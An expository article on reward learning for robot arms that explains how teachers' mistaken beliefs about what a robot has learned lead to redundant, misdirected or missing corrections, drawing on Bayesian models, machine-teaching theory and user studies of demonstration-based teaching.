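# How teachers' beliefs about what a robot has learned affect the quality of their corrections

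## How people correct a robot's objective, and what they can be wrong about

Reward learning is a branch of robotics in which a robot infers its objective (what people want it to do) from their behaviour, whereas in conventional programming an engineer writes the objective in advance. People provide evidence of the objective by guiding the robot's arm through the task, pushing it when it goes wrong, or answering questions about which of two motions they prefer. The person who does this is the teacher. A correction is any input the teacher gives to change what the robot has learned, such as a push on the arm or another demonstration.

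Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* that people who teach robots typically can't see what the robot already knows. A human pupil nods, fidgets or looks confused. Without such signs, the teacher guesses what the robot knows, and that guess determines what the teacher corrects next. Understanding how the guess can be wrong requires knowing what the robot stores and how an input changes it.

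### The cup task and its reward

A robot arm carrying a cup of coffee across a table should keep the cup upright, hold it low over the table, and stay away from a laptop and from people. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) had people correct an arm on individual requirements like these. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) combined all four in one task, first in simulation and then on a real arm.

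Each requirement corresponds to a feature, a measurable aspect of the robot's behaviour. These are the four in the simulated version:

| Feature | Measurement | The teacher wants | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cup | how closely the gripper's upward axis lines up with the vertical | upright | positive |
| Table | height of the gripper above the table | low | negative |
| Laptop | horizontal distance from gripper to laptop | far | positive |
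| People | horizontal distance from gripper to person | far | positive |

The weight is the number that says how much a feature counts and in which direction. Multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results gives the reward of a state s:

R(s) = θ·φ(s)

where φ(s) is the list of feature values and θ the list of weights. For a whole path the robot adds up the rewards of the states along it, which comes to θ·Φ, with Φ the feature totals of the path. Merker and colleagues, like Losey and colleagues, give the robot the features in advance. The robot can therefore measure its distance from the laptop from the start, and what it lacks is θ. Its current best guess at θ is its reward estimate, and when it performs the task on its own, in what researchers call a rollout, it follows the path that scores highest under that estimate.

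### From an action to a belief about the weights

The robot cannot observe θ, so it needs a rule that connects θ with what the teacher does. The usual rule assumes that people choose better actions more often than worse ones, without always choosing the best:

p(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

Here a is the teacher's action in state s. Q(s, a) is the value of that action under the weights θ, meaning the sum of future rewards, with later ones discounted, if the teacher takes a now and acts optimally afterwards. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to". The number β describes how reliably the teacher picks good actions. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, so the teacher's behaviour carries no information. As β grows, the teacher becomes more likely to choose the best action. This is the Boltzmann model, which psychologists and economists also use for human choice. In *Reward-rational (implicit)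 choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) derive it by assuming as little as possible about a person who settles, on average, for an option within some margin of the best one.

The robot's belief b(θ) assigns a probability to every candidate set of weights. After each action the robot updates it by Bayes' rule:

b′(θ) ∝ p(a | s, θ) b(θ)

Candidates under which the action was likely gain probability, and the others lose it.

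As an example with invented numbers, suppose the robot considers only two candidate objectives. Under one, the laptop matters, and a detour around it is worth one unit more than the straight path. Under the other, the laptop doesn't matter, and the straight path is worth one unit more because it is shorter. The robot starts at 50% for each, with β = 1. The model gives the detour a probability of 73% if the laptop matters and 27% if it doesn't, so one demonstrated detour raises the robot's belief that the laptop matters to 73%. A second detour raises it to 88%, and a third to 95%. With β = 3, a single detour would raise it to 95%.

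Neither formula has a term for what the teacher believes about the robot. In the model, the teacher acts only on the task reward. If the teacher shows the detour a third time only because the robot seems slow to learn, the update is the same as if a teacher who didn't think that had shown it.

Using a single β also means assuming that the teacher is equally careful about every feature. Merker and colleagues drop this assumption and give each feature its own β. If a teacher was busy keeping the cup level and passed the laptop at a different distance each time, the β for the laptop is close to zero, so every possible laptop weight explains the demonstrations equally well. The laptop is then an underspecified feature, and the robot cannot tell from the demonstrations whether the teacher is indifferent to it or was attending to something else.

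### What a demonstration, a push and an answer convey

How much a robot can learn from an input depends on what else the teacher could have done. Jeon and colleagues therefore treat every input as a choice from a set of options. The options are all the paths the teacher might have shown for a demonstration, all the ways of displacing the arm at that moment for a physical correction, and only the two motions presented for a comparison.

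They illustrate the difference with a small grid world in which an agent crosses a room with a rug, and the unknown weights concern walking on the rug, getting it dirty and reaching the goal. A comparison between two paths rules out the half of the possible weights that favour walking on the rug, but it gives no information about the goal because both paths end there. A demonstration rules out more, since some of the paths the person did not take miss the goal and others graze the rug. A correction rules out almost as much as a demonstration, but it also gives no information about the goal because every corrected path still ends there. Likewise, in the cup task, a full demonstration gives information about all four features, to the extent that the teacher attended to them, while a push near the laptop gives information about the features it changes.

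Losey and colleagues work out what happens after a push. The robot takes the force at the point of contact and bends its planned path smoothly around that point, leaving both ends in place. It treats the bent path as the one the teacher would have preferred, and compares feature totals:

new θ̂ = old θ̂ + α (Φ of the bent path − Φ of the planned path)

where θ̂ is the reward estimate and α sets the size of the step. If the push takes the cup further from the laptop, the laptop total rises and so does the laptop weight. The robot then replans the rest of the motion with the new weights. It keeps a single best estimate here, because maintaining a full belief would take too long while someone is holding the arm. One push may well shift more features than the teacher had in mind.

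People can mix these inputs. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, describe a demonstration as an outline of the whole task, a correction as a repair to one stretch of motion, and a preference as a ranking of complete runs. If the robot has the right features, it can combine the inputs by multiplying their probabilities under θ. However, errors can also carry over from one input to the next. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), which covers robots that ask questions after learning from demonstrations, starts from the premise that a belief built on imperfect demonstrations brings their mistakes about underspecified features into the questioning.

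### The teacher's mental model

In human-robot interaction, a person's mental model of a robot is their set of beliefs about what it can do and how it works. Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025) add, in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, that people tend to build this model by projecting their own experience onto the robot. The beliefs that matter for a teacher are about what the robot has learned, what it can learn, and what it does with each input. These beliefs can be wrong on at least four points.

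Teachers can misjudge how much the robot knows. In the toy case above, a teacher who assumes the robot started with no bias would expect it to be 95% sure about the laptop after three detours. But if the robot started at 5% because of a strong bias towards short paths, three detours bring it only to 51%, and a teacher who stops there has given too few corrections. A teacher who underestimates the robot makes the opposite mistake, such as demonstrating again how to keep a cup upright when the robot has already learned this. Huang and colleagues measure this error as the mental-model discrepancy, which is the teacher's rating of the robot's understanding, on a scale from 0 to 1, minus the robot's actual performance. A teacher who rates it 0.9 when the robot performs at 0.5 has a discrepancy of +0.4.

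A teacher may also be roughly right about how much the robot has learned overall and still blame the wrong feature. Suppose the robot has learned to stay low but gives no weight to distance from the laptop. Its path runs over the laptop, so it lifts the cup to clear the open lid. The teacher sees that the cup is too high and pushes the arm down. Under the update rule, the push strengthens the weight on height, which was already fine. It doesn't change the laptop weight, because the laptop feature measures horizontal distance and the push was vertical.

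Some things a robot cannot learn, however good the teaching. If its designer never gave it a laptop feature, a push away from the laptop has no laptop weight to change. If the same push moves the cup closer to a person, the robot lowers its weight on people instead. Huang and colleagues simulated such learners by deleting one feature. They also simulated learners that kept separate weights for each bin they sorted objects into, although the teacher had one general rule in mind. In the cup task, the equivalent would be an arm with a separate set of weights for every spot where it can put the cup down. Neither kind of learner could master the task. Mehta and Losey expect missing features to be common in practice, because robots will face tasks that nobody foresaw. They replace the fixed list of features with a neural network that learns the reward from scratch. This solves the problem of missing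 features, but it also removes the short list of named weights that a teacher could have asked about.

Fourth, teachers can be wrong about how and when an input takes effect. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) orders robots by when they update: never, once after the session, after each episode or milestone, or continuously. Suppose a teacher assumes that an arm learns continuously, but it actually processes the day's corrections overnight. The teacher pushes the cup away from the laptop, sees the arm carry it over the laptop again on the next run, and concludes that the push was too weak. An arm that never updates can instead lead the teacher to think it has learned. Under impedance control, the most common way for an arm to respond to contact, the arm behaves like a spring attached to its planned path. It gives way under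 the teacher's hand, then returns to the old route with the old weights.

People can misunderstand how a robot arm works even when it learns immediately from their corrections. One participant in the study by Losey and colleagues said that after a hard enough push "it would seem to fall into another mode". The algorithm had only one mode, and a harder push changed the weights more because it bent the path further.

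These errors can lead to the same correction. A teacher who shows the robot the laptop detour for the fifth time may think it has learned little, may not know that it has no laptop feature, or may expect it to update right away when it updates only at night. To tell which, an experimenter has to ask the teacher or vary what the robot reveals.

### Why the robot's path does not show its weights

Watching the robot work helps people check their beliefs about it, but Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, note that repeated deployments show only parts of what a robot has learned. One reason is that the robot follows whichever path has the highest θ·Φ, and many different θ pick out the same path. Doubling every weight, for instance, does not change which path scores highest.

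Different weights that happen to produce the same behaviour in a particular layout are more troublesome. Suppose the laptop stands in front of its owner, and the arm can pass both of them at 20 centimetres or both at 60. A robot with a weight on people alone takes the wider route, and so does a robot with a weight on the laptop alone. A teacher who watches either one sees the cup stay clear of the laptop. If the owner then moves to the other side of the table, so that the arm must pass close to one or the other, the robot with a weight on people alone passes the laptop at 20 centimetres.

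In simulations by Merker and colleagues, the robot's behaviour scored well from the outset even when the demonstrations neglected height above the table, because paths that did well on the other three features tended to do well on height too. A teacher judging by results would have found nothing to correct.

People can learn a little more about a robot's plan by touch than by sight alone. Losey and colleagues kept their robot arm pulling towards its planned path while a person pushed it, because without that resistance people cannot easily infer where the robot is heading or whether they need to correct it again. Even so, the ten participants, all with technical backgrounds, did not find the learning arm easier to predict than one that ignored their corrections. On a seven-point scale, they rated the learning arm 4.7 for predictability and the other arm 4.9. They could clearly tell that the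 first arm was learning, and rated its understanding of their wishes at 5.1, against 1.7 for the other. With ten people, the comparison is rough, but it suggests that someone can notice that a robot learns without being able to predict how it will respond to the next push.

Teachers also can't tell from a robot's path how confident it is in its estimate. In the toy case, a robot that maximises expected reward takes the detour as soon as its belief that the laptop matters passes 50%, so a robot at 51% takes the same path as one at 95%. If the teacher then carelessly demonstrates one straight path, the first robot's belief drops to 28% and it goes back to carrying coffee over the laptop, while the second's drops to 88% and it keeps taking the detour.

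## How a wrong belief makes a correction less useful

A teacher's mistaken belief about the robot affects what the robot learns only if it changes what the teacher does. The natural way to measure the harm is by how useful the teacher's correction is, meaning how far it moves the robot's reward estimate towards the weights the teacher wants. By this measure, a flawless demonstration of how to hold a cup upright is almost useless if the robot already holds cups upright, while a clumsy push away from the laptop may be very useful.

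While the robot still has something wrong, a correction can be targeted, redundant, misdirected or missing. A targeted correction addresses a feature the robot has wrong, as when the teacher pushes the cup away from a laptop the robot hasn't learned to avoid. A redundant correction repeats what the robot has already learned. A misdirected correction responds to a real fault but changes the wrong feature, as when the teacher pushes down on the arm that had risen only to clear the laptop's lid. A correction is missing when the teacher doesn't give it, usually because they think the robot has already learned the feature. Redundant and missing corrections easily occur together, since a teacher who has time for three corrections and uses them all on the cup's tilt has none left for the laptop.

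### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The robot in the cup task is deciding whether each of three features matters at all. It gives a probability of 0.95 that keeping the cup upright matters, 0.90 that height above the table matters, and 0.30 that distance from the laptop matters. In fact, all three matter. Each correction concerns one feature and is 4.5 times as likely if that feature matters as if it doesn't. The Boltzmann model gives roughly this ratio at β = 1.5 when the corrected motion is worth one unit more. The features are independent, so a correction about one doesn't change the robot's belief about the others.

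Under Bayes' rule, a correction multiplies the odds by 4.5. A probability of 0.30 means odds of 3 to 7, and one laptop correction raises them to 13.5 to 7, a probability of 0.66. The gain in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the truth's new probability to its old one, so a correction that doubles the probability gains one bit.

| Correction | Before | After | Gain in bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
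| Laptop, first time | 0.30 | 0.66 | 1.13 |
| Laptop, second time | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Laptop, third time | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| Height above the table | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| Upright cup | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.06 |

The first laptop correction gains about twenty times as much as the uprightness correction, although the teacher may put the same effort into both. Because the features are independent, the probability that the robot assigns to the truth about all three is the product of their separate probabilities, or 0.26. Two laptop corrections raise it to 0.77, while two uprightness corrections raise it only to 0.27.

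Stopping early also limits what the robot learns. After one laptop correction, the robot's belief is at 0.66. If it takes the detour whenever its belief passes 50%, as in the earlier toy case, the arm now goes around the laptop and the teacher sees nothing left to fix. A teacher who stops there misses the 0.45 bits from a second correction and leaves the robot easy to mislead, since one careless demonstration straight past the laptop would put its belief back at 0.30. A teacher who never corrects the laptop leaves the robot without 1.74 of the 1.96 bits it needs to be certain about all three features.

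A misdirected correction can be worse than no correction. If the teacher pushes the arm down because it looks too high, the robot gains 0.12 bits about height. But the same push might also move the cup sideways towards the laptop, a movement that is 4.5 times more likely if the laptop doesn't matter. The robot's estimate of the probability that the laptop matters would then fall from 0.30 to 0.09, a loss of 1.79 bits.

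Real features are rarely independent. If the robot expects people who care about laptops to care about bystanders too, a correction about one also teaches it about the other, so picking the wrong feature does less harm than the table suggests.

Counting bits has a further limitation when the weights can take any value. Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, study a teacher who shows the robot two motions and marks the better one. Each pair rules out some of the candidate weights. They score the robot by its alignment φ, the average cosine between the candidate weights and the true ones, which is 1 when every candidate points in the right direction. One pair changes it by

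Δφ = (2^b − 1) · Q

where b is the number of bits the pair removes from the belief and Q is the current alignment minus the average alignment of the candidates that the pair rules out. Suppose φ is 0.6 and a pair rules out half of the belief, which is one bit. If the discarded half had an average alignment of 0.4, φ rises to 0.8. If the discarded half happened to be the better one, at 0.7, φ falls to 0.5, even though the pair was correct and the true weights are still among the candidates. So a correction can tell the robot a good deal and still leave its average guess worse for the time being.

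### Machine teaching

Machine teaching is the study of how a teacher who already knows the answer should choose examples for a learner. The teacher can be a person or a program. In the basic version, the teacher works out how each possible example would change the learner and gives the one that would improve it most.

Knowing the answer gives a teacher a large advantage. Suppose the only unknown is how close to the laptop is too close, somewhere between 1 and 128 centimetres. A teacher who knows that the limit is 30 can convey it to the centimetre with two examples, one at 30 marked acceptable and one at 29 marked too close. A robot that asks its own yes-or-no questions can at best halve the range with each question, so it needs seven questions.

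People seem to choose demonstrations in roughly this spirit. *Showing versus Doing* gives a formula for someone who demonstrates in order to teach:

P(demonstration j | reward R) ∝ P(observer infers R | j)^α

In the model, a teacher is more likely to choose a demonstration the more strongly it would lead an observer to the right reward, and α sets how strictly the teacher follows this rule. People's demonstrations matched the model's qualitative predictions in two experiments, one where they taught which goal to reach in a small grid and another where they taught rewards that depended on features. However, the observer in the model is the one the teacher imagines, and a robot may draw different conclusions from the same demonstration.

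The cost of having the wrong learner in mind can be written down directly. Let b be the robot's belief, b̃ what the teacher thinks that belief is, and g a score for how good a belief is. The teacher chooses

ĉ = the correction c with the highest g(b̃ after c)

and the loss is

g(b after the best correction) − g(b after ĉ).

A teacher in the cup example who swaps the two features believes that the robot is at 0.30 on uprightness and 0.95 on the laptop, so they correct uprightness and expect the robot to gain 1.13 bits. It gains 0.06, so the loss is just over one bit. A teacher who puts the laptop at 0.50 when the robot is at 0.30 is also wrong, but still corrects the laptop, so the loss on that correction is zero. However, this teacher believes that the correction brought the robot to 0.82 when it is actually at 0.66, so if they consider 0.80 good enough, they stop too early.

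Mirenzi and Admoni put a limit on the loss for a teacher whose picture of the robot is out of date. Their example is a household robot that learns to set the table from several family members. One person teaches it about the cutlery on Monday, and another corrects the position of the mug on Thursday. When the first person comes back, they teach the mug again because they don't know that the robot has already learned it. If D is the amount of teaching, in bits, that the robot has absorbed without this teacher's knowledge, then

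bits the robot gains ≥ bits the teacher expects it to gain − D.

If a teacher expects a correction to convey two bits but is unaware of half a bit that the robot has already learned, the correction is sure to convey at least one and a half. If the teacher is unaware of two bits, the guaranteed minimum is zero, and the whole correction may be redundant. After a redundant correction, the teacher at least knows for certain that the robot has learned this point, so D shrinks by exactly the number of redundant bits.

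The result holds only for noiseless corrections and for teachers who don't know everything the robot has learned. It doesn't cover teachers who believe the robot has learned things it hasn't, which is the error that leads to missing corrections. When other people have taught the robot a great deal, D can also exceed what the teacher expects to deliver. The bound then guarantees nothing, even though most of the correction may get through.

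Mirenzi and Admoni also simulated the effect, using between 10 and 30 unknown weights and four teachers who took turns of two rounds each. When every teacher had up-to-date beliefs about what the robot had learned, the robot needed about 0.8 rounds per weight to reach an alignment of 0.8. It needed about 1.1 when each teacher knew only about their own lessons, and about 1.6 when it chose its own questions instead. With 20 weights, that comes to roughly 16, 22 and 32 rounds. Outdated beliefs removed a little over a third of the teachers' advantage over the robot's own questions, though teaching was still faster.

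### Two simulated teachers with incomplete knowledge

Huang and colleagues built two simulated teachers that do not know what the robot initially believes, and tested whether signals from the robot improved their teaching. The task was to sort 50 objects into three bins, with three numbers describing each object and each bin. The robot considered 1,000 candidate sets of weights. Its score g was the probability that it would put an object in the right bin, averaged over all objects and over its belief about the weights. When the teacher picked up an object, a robot that gave feedback indicated which bin it expected the teacher to choose, moving faster when it was more confident.

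Both teachers know exactly how the robot updates its belief after an example, but they don't know its prior (the belief it starts with) or which features it uses.

The simpler one, which Huang and colleagues call the iterative teacher, keeps a single running guess about the robot's belief. It starts by assuming that the robot assigns equal probability to every set of weights. If the robot predicts a bin that doesn't fit this guess, or moves at a clearly different speed from the one the guess implies, the teacher revises the guess by Bayes' rule. Otherwise, it leaves the guess alone. Huang and colleagues added this condition because a teacher whose guess was already right would otherwise keep adjusting it and teach worse. The teacher then calculates what the robot's score would be after each possible example, gives the one that leads to the highest score, and updates its guess to include what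 the robot has just learned.

The uncertainty-aware teacher keeps a list of possible robots. When the question is whether a feature is missing, the list has four entries: a robot with all three features, and three robots that each lack a different one. The teacher initially considers the complete robot ten times as likely as each of the others (77% against about 8%). After each signal, it raises the probability of the robots that would have made that prediction and lowers the rest. It then chooses the example with the best expected result across the whole list. It may choose an example that is second best for the most likely robot because that example also works for the others.

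Huang and colleagues compared both teachers with one that chose examples at random. They ran 100 trials for each of three mismatches between the robot and what the teachers assumed about it. In two, the robot was one of the unteachable learners from the previous section, which either ignored a feature or kept separate weights for each bin. In the third, the prior mismatch, the robot had every feature it needed but started with a strong bias towards one randomly chosen set of weights. If one candidate's dot product with the favoured weights was 0.1 lower than another's, it started out about 150 times less likely.

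Feedback made the teaching more effective only under the prior mismatch. This follows from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the probability of each candidate by how well it explains the example. A biased robot gives the right weights a very small probability, but enough good examples can make it large, and a teacher who has noticed the bias can choose examples that count against it. A robot without the necessary feature has no candidate that matches the teacher's rule, so the probability of the right weights is zero and stays zero after any number of examples. The same is true of the robot with separate weights for each bin. Since no examples could teach these robots the task, choosing better ones made no difference.

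Feedback improved the teachers' estimates of the robot more widely. Without it, they considerably overestimated how well the robot was doing. With it, the uncertainty-aware teacher quickly identified which robot it was teaching under all three mismatches, and its estimate of the score became nearly perfect. This helps even when the robot cannot learn the task, because the teacher can tell when more examples are pointless and which feature is missing. The iterative teacher also tracked the robot well in most conditions.

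Huang and colleagues point out that it was generous to assume the uncertainty-aware teacher's list always contained the true robot. A person who has never considered that an arm might be unable to perceive laptops does not have that robot on their list. Even so, in the later studies by Huang and colleagues, people who taught under similar conditions showed much the same pattern of benefit from feedback.

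### When the robot lacks a feature

A missing feature sets a ceiling on what a robot can learn, and the height of that ceiling depends on how much the feature matters. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, worked out how much. (Inverse reinforcement learning is the technical name for inferring a reward from behaviour.) In their set-up the true reward depends on features φ(s), but the learner observes only Aφ(s), where A is a matrix that describes its view of the world. In the simplest case, A just drops some of the features. They define the teaching risk as

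ρ(A; w*) = max ⟨w*, v⟩ over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1

where w* is the vector of true weights, scaled to length 1. The condition Av = 0 selects the differences between behaviours that the learner cannot perceive, and the maximum is the most reward that can depend on a difference of that kind.

If the cup task's four weights are equally large, each has a size of 0.5. The teaching risk ρ is then 0 for a robot that has all four features, 0.5 for one that lacks the laptop feature, and 0.71 for one that lacks both the laptop and the people features. When a learner perfectly matches the teacher's behaviour in every respect it can observe, their true rewards differ by at most ρ times the distance between the feature totals of the two behaviours. If the match is only approximate, the limit is somewhat higher.

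Haug and colleagues use a row of five cells to show that the best behaviour can be a poor lesson for such a learner. The rewards from left to right are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the learner can perceive only whether it is in the middle cell. The best behaviour is to go right and alternate between the last two cells. To the learner, this looks the same as going left and alternating between the two worst cells, because both involve the same visits to the middle. It may therefore match the demonstration in every way it can perceive and still earn the lowest rewards. If the teacher instead alternates between the middle cell and the one to its right, the only other behaviour that looks the same is alternating between the middle cell and the one to its left. This lowers the most the learner can earn, but makes its worst outcome much less bad.

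The teacher can choose this safer lesson only if they know what the learner can't perceive. Haug and colleagues assume the teacher knows this. A teacher who believes the learner perceives all five cells would give the optimal demonstration, which is the one that risks the worst result.

One remedy is to give the learner the features it is missing, for example by installing a sensor. A procedure called TRGREEDY adds whichever available feature lowers the teaching risk most, then lets the learner train on demonstrations again. In simulated grids, it did much better than adding features at random. A procedure that simulated the learner's training for every candidate feature did slightly better still, but it was far slower and required the teacher to know the learner's algorithm. With TRGREEDY, the teacher needs to know only what the learner can't perceive. The simulations also showed that the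 theoretical limit is pessimistic, since learners often did well when the teaching risk was fairly high. Their results varied less as the risk fell.

### Errors about the starting point and about the speed of learning

Huang and colleagues gave their teachers perfect knowledge of how the robot updates. *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* (Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens when the teacher is wrong about that too, and finds that some errors do much more damage than others. The task was sorting images of moths and butterflies, so the results apply to robot rewards only by analogy.

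Their learner keeps a score for every candidate rule. Each example that a rule gets wrong multiplies that rule's score by 1 − η, where η is the learning rate. At η = 1, a single counterexample eliminates a rule, and at η = 0.5 it halves the score. The teacher chooses all the examples in advance, picking the smallest set that should bring the learner's expected error below a target ε.

If the teacher is wrong only about the learner's initial scores, the harm is limited. When each of the teacher's estimates is at most a fraction δ₁ too low or δ₂ too high, the learner's final error is at most

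ε (1 + δ₂) / (1 − δ₁).

When estimates are off by up to 50% either way, the final error is at most three times the target, but this limit grows quickly with the size of the mistake. In the toy case from the previous section, the teacher assumed that the robot's starting belief was 50% when it was 5%. The factor there is 19, which accounts for the robot's entire shortfall after three detours. This is also why the strong biases in Huang and colleagues' simulations left so much to correct through feedback, although errors about a prior are the milder kind.

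Errors about the learning rate η have no such limit. A wrong learning rate adds a new error with every example, whereas a wrong prior throws off the odds by a fixed factor that a few extra examples can make up for. Devidze and colleagues prove that for any misjudgement of η, however small, there are tasks where the learner ends up with an error of at least one half, no better than flipping a coin. Suppose the true rate is 0.5 and the teacher believes it is 0.9. The teacher thinks three examples are enough to reduce a wrong rule's score to a thousandth of its starting value. After three, the score is still at an eighth, and reaching a thousandth would take ten. If the teacher instead believes the rate is 0.1, they give 66 examples where ten would do.

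Devidze and colleagues identify two ways that misjudging the learning rate makes teaching fail: the teacher misjudges how useful each example is, or when the learner has seen enough examples. In their experiments with 160 images and 67 candidate rules, stopping at the wrong point seemed to be the main cause. They suggest that the teacher check the learner's progress during teaching to decide when to stop. A person correcting a robot can only partly do this, because rollouts don't show how confident the robot is.

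The researchers also let the teacher be slightly wrong about the features the learner uses. Teaching still worked reasonably well as long as small shifts in the features left the candidate rules' classifications of most images unchanged. This error is much milder than those Haug and colleagues studied, where the learner lacks a feature altogether.

### What recent work assumes about the teacher

Much of the theory still assumes a teacher who makes none of these mistakes. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, study how to teach a reward with a mixture of demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and emergency stops. Their teacher knows the true reward weights and how every training environment works, and all feedback is free of noise. The method first picks the environments that can reveal the most about the weights,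 then picks feedback within them until it has covered all they can reveal. In simulated grid worlds, it taught rewards that led to perfect behaviour in layouts the learner had never encountered, while the same amount of feedback spread evenly across environments did not. Larian and colleagues leave noisy human feedback to future work.

When Larian and colleagues allowed five pieces of feedback of one type, demonstrations left the fewest candidate weights. This supports the advantage of demonstrations over corrections that Jeon and colleagues illustrated with the rug. Each correction places only one constraint on the weights, so its usefulness depends more on how well a real teacher chooses it.

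Larian and colleagues also prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the weights ambiguous. As long as the laptop stands in front of its owner, as in the earlier example, no push can show whether the robot should avoid the laptop or the owner. Moving the laptop would help most, but the teacher has no reason to do so unless they know about the ambiguity.

Some recent work relaxes these assumptions. Most models of machine teaching assume that the learner never makes a mistake in its reasoning, according to *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* (Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo, 2026), which studies teachers who have to allow for such mistakes. Mirenzi and Admoni model a teacher whose beliefs about the robot can go out of date but who still knows the true reward. In *What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026), the learner estimates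 the teacher's mistaken beliefs about it and adjusts its feedback accordingly. In a study with people, this made the teachers' actions significantly more informative.

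## What teachers do when they cannot see what the robot has learned

People who teach a robot without seeing what it has learned often stop before it can do the whole task, and they also repeat demonstrations it no longer needs. In *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, Sena and Howard (2019) measured both errors in two experiments with people who had no background in robotics or machine learning. Their robots learned to imitate movements and had no reward weights, but the teachers still had to guess how well the robot could generalise from a few demonstrations.

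### A model of the teacher's guess

Sena and Howard's main example is a robot arm that removes unhealthy plants from a tray. Let B be everything the robot should be able to do, such as picking a plant from any position in the tray, and R everything it can do so far. The teacher has given a set of demonstrations b and has watched a few rollouts r. From these rollouts and their own expectations and biases Q, the teacher forms an estimate R̃ of what the robot can do:

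R̃ = ω(r, Q)

The next demonstration depends on this estimate, on the teacher's idea B̃ of the task, on the demonstrations so far, and again on Q:

next demonstration = Ω(R̃, B̃, b, Q)

Splitting the process into two steps distinguishes teachers who misjudge the robot (a fault in ω) from teachers who judge it correctly but demonstrate badly (a fault in Ω). In the model, teachers learn what the robot can really do only by watching rollouts, and they usually watch only a few. One rollout in the plant task takes about 25 seconds, so watching the robot try all 100 plants would take over 40 minutes.

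Sena and Howard score a teacher by efficacy, the share of the task that the robot ends up able to do, and by efficiency, which is efficacy per demonstration:

efficacy = |R ∩ B| / |B|

efficiency = efficacy / |b|

If six demonstrations enable the robot to pick 90 of the 100 plants, the efficacy is 90% and the efficiency 15%. Three more demonstrations that add nothing lower the efficiency to 10%. Teaching can fail in three ways:

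| Failure | Definition | Suggested cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incorrect demonstration | The teacher shows something that isn't an example of the task | A slip, or too little practice with the arm |
| Undemonstrated state | The teacher stops while the robot still can't do part of the task | The teacher overestimates the robot |
| Ambiguous demonstration | The demonstration barely changes the efficacy | The teacher underestimates what each demonstration teaches |

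Sena and Howard used the demonstrations and the robot's performance to count undemonstrated states, which result from missing corrections, and ambiguous demonstrations, which are redundant corrections. They inferred the causes, as they report no measurement of what the teachers believed. A teacher might also repeat a demonstration because they have misjudged which part of the task the robot hasn't learned, while being roughly right about how much it can do.

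### Stopping too soon in a maze

In the first experiment, 30 people guided a light robot arm by hand through a small maze with two obstacles. The arm had to learn to reach the goal from anywhere in a 20 by 6 centimetre start zone, and Sena and Howard tested it from 140 points there. Each person taught the task under three conditions. In one, they gave as many demonstrations as they thought the robot needed, without feedback. In another, after each demonstration they saw a picture of the maze with the path the robot would now take from every test point, in green if it succeeded and in red if it failed. In the remaining condition, they saw the same picture and followed rules about where to demonstrate next, such as staying within 4 centimetres of a successful starting point and moving towards the area with the most red.

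The median efficiency was 7.6% without feedback, 13.4% with the picture, and 14% with the picture and the rules. Both kinds of feedback were significantly better than none but did not differ significantly from each other. Once people could see where the robot failed, they apparently needed little advice about what to show it, although results varied less among people who had the rules.

Without feedback, people tended to give too few demonstrations. Seven of the 30 taught the robot reasonably well, and most did badly. With the picture, everyone came close to covering the whole start zone. Sena and Howard conclude that the unguided teachers had overestimated the robot. Practice may explain some of the improvement, since everyone taught under all three conditions and the paper doesn't mention varying the order.

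### Which rollouts help a teacher

Drawing every possible path is practical for a flat maze, but not for an arm that moves in three dimensions among 100 plants. The second experiment therefore tested which rollouts a teacher should watch. Sena and Howard recruited 36 people at a horticultural production site who were familiar with plants but not with robots, and divided them into four groups of nine. Each person taught the arm to pick plants from a tray and drop them in a bin, in three sessions of up to 15 minutes each.

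One group saw no rollouts until a session was over. Another watched the robot repeat the task on the plant they had just used for a demonstration. A third group could ask for a rollout at any time and choose the plant. After every demonstration, the last group watched the robot try the same five plants, one in each corner of the tray and one in the centre.

| What the teacher saw during teaching | Mean efficiency | Redundant demonstrations | Undemonstrated states |
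| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 12.8% | 54 | 499 |
| The plant just demonstrated | 13.9% | 51 | 619 |
| Plants the teacher chose | 15.3% | 39 | 485 |
| Four corners and the centre | 23.5% | 6 | 827 |

Only testing the robot on the five fixed plants raised efficiency significantly. A replay of the last demonstration shows that the robot can copy it, but not how it will do on the rest of the tray. The replay did seem to help teachers notice slips, because theirs was the only group in which nobody demonstrated on the wrong plant. Teachers who chose their own tests could have picked the corners and the centre, but as a group they did little better than those who saw nothing. Sena and Howard take this to mean that beginners don't know how to test whether a robot has generalised.

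Efficiency rose by roughly 70 to 80% in the two experiments. The abstract gives the improvements as about 169–180%, but those figures are ratios of the new efficiency to the old. In the maze, 13.4% is about 1.8 times 7.6%, and in the plant task, 23.5% is about 1.7 times the average of the other three groups. In the third plant session, the group with the five fixed plants reached 27%, about 2.2 times the average of the others. In the first session, it had not been significantly ahead of the groups that watched a replay or chose their own plants, so these teachers may have needed time to learn how to use what they saw.

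Seeing the right rollouts made teaching in the plant task more efficient by reducing repetition, but the group with the five fixed plants left the most states undemonstrated. Sena and Howard suggest that these teachers either stopped too early or ran out of time. Five rollouts take about two minutes, which leaves room for at most seven demonstrations in a session. This limit may also have inflated the group's efficiency, because the first few demonstrations tend to teach a robot the most.

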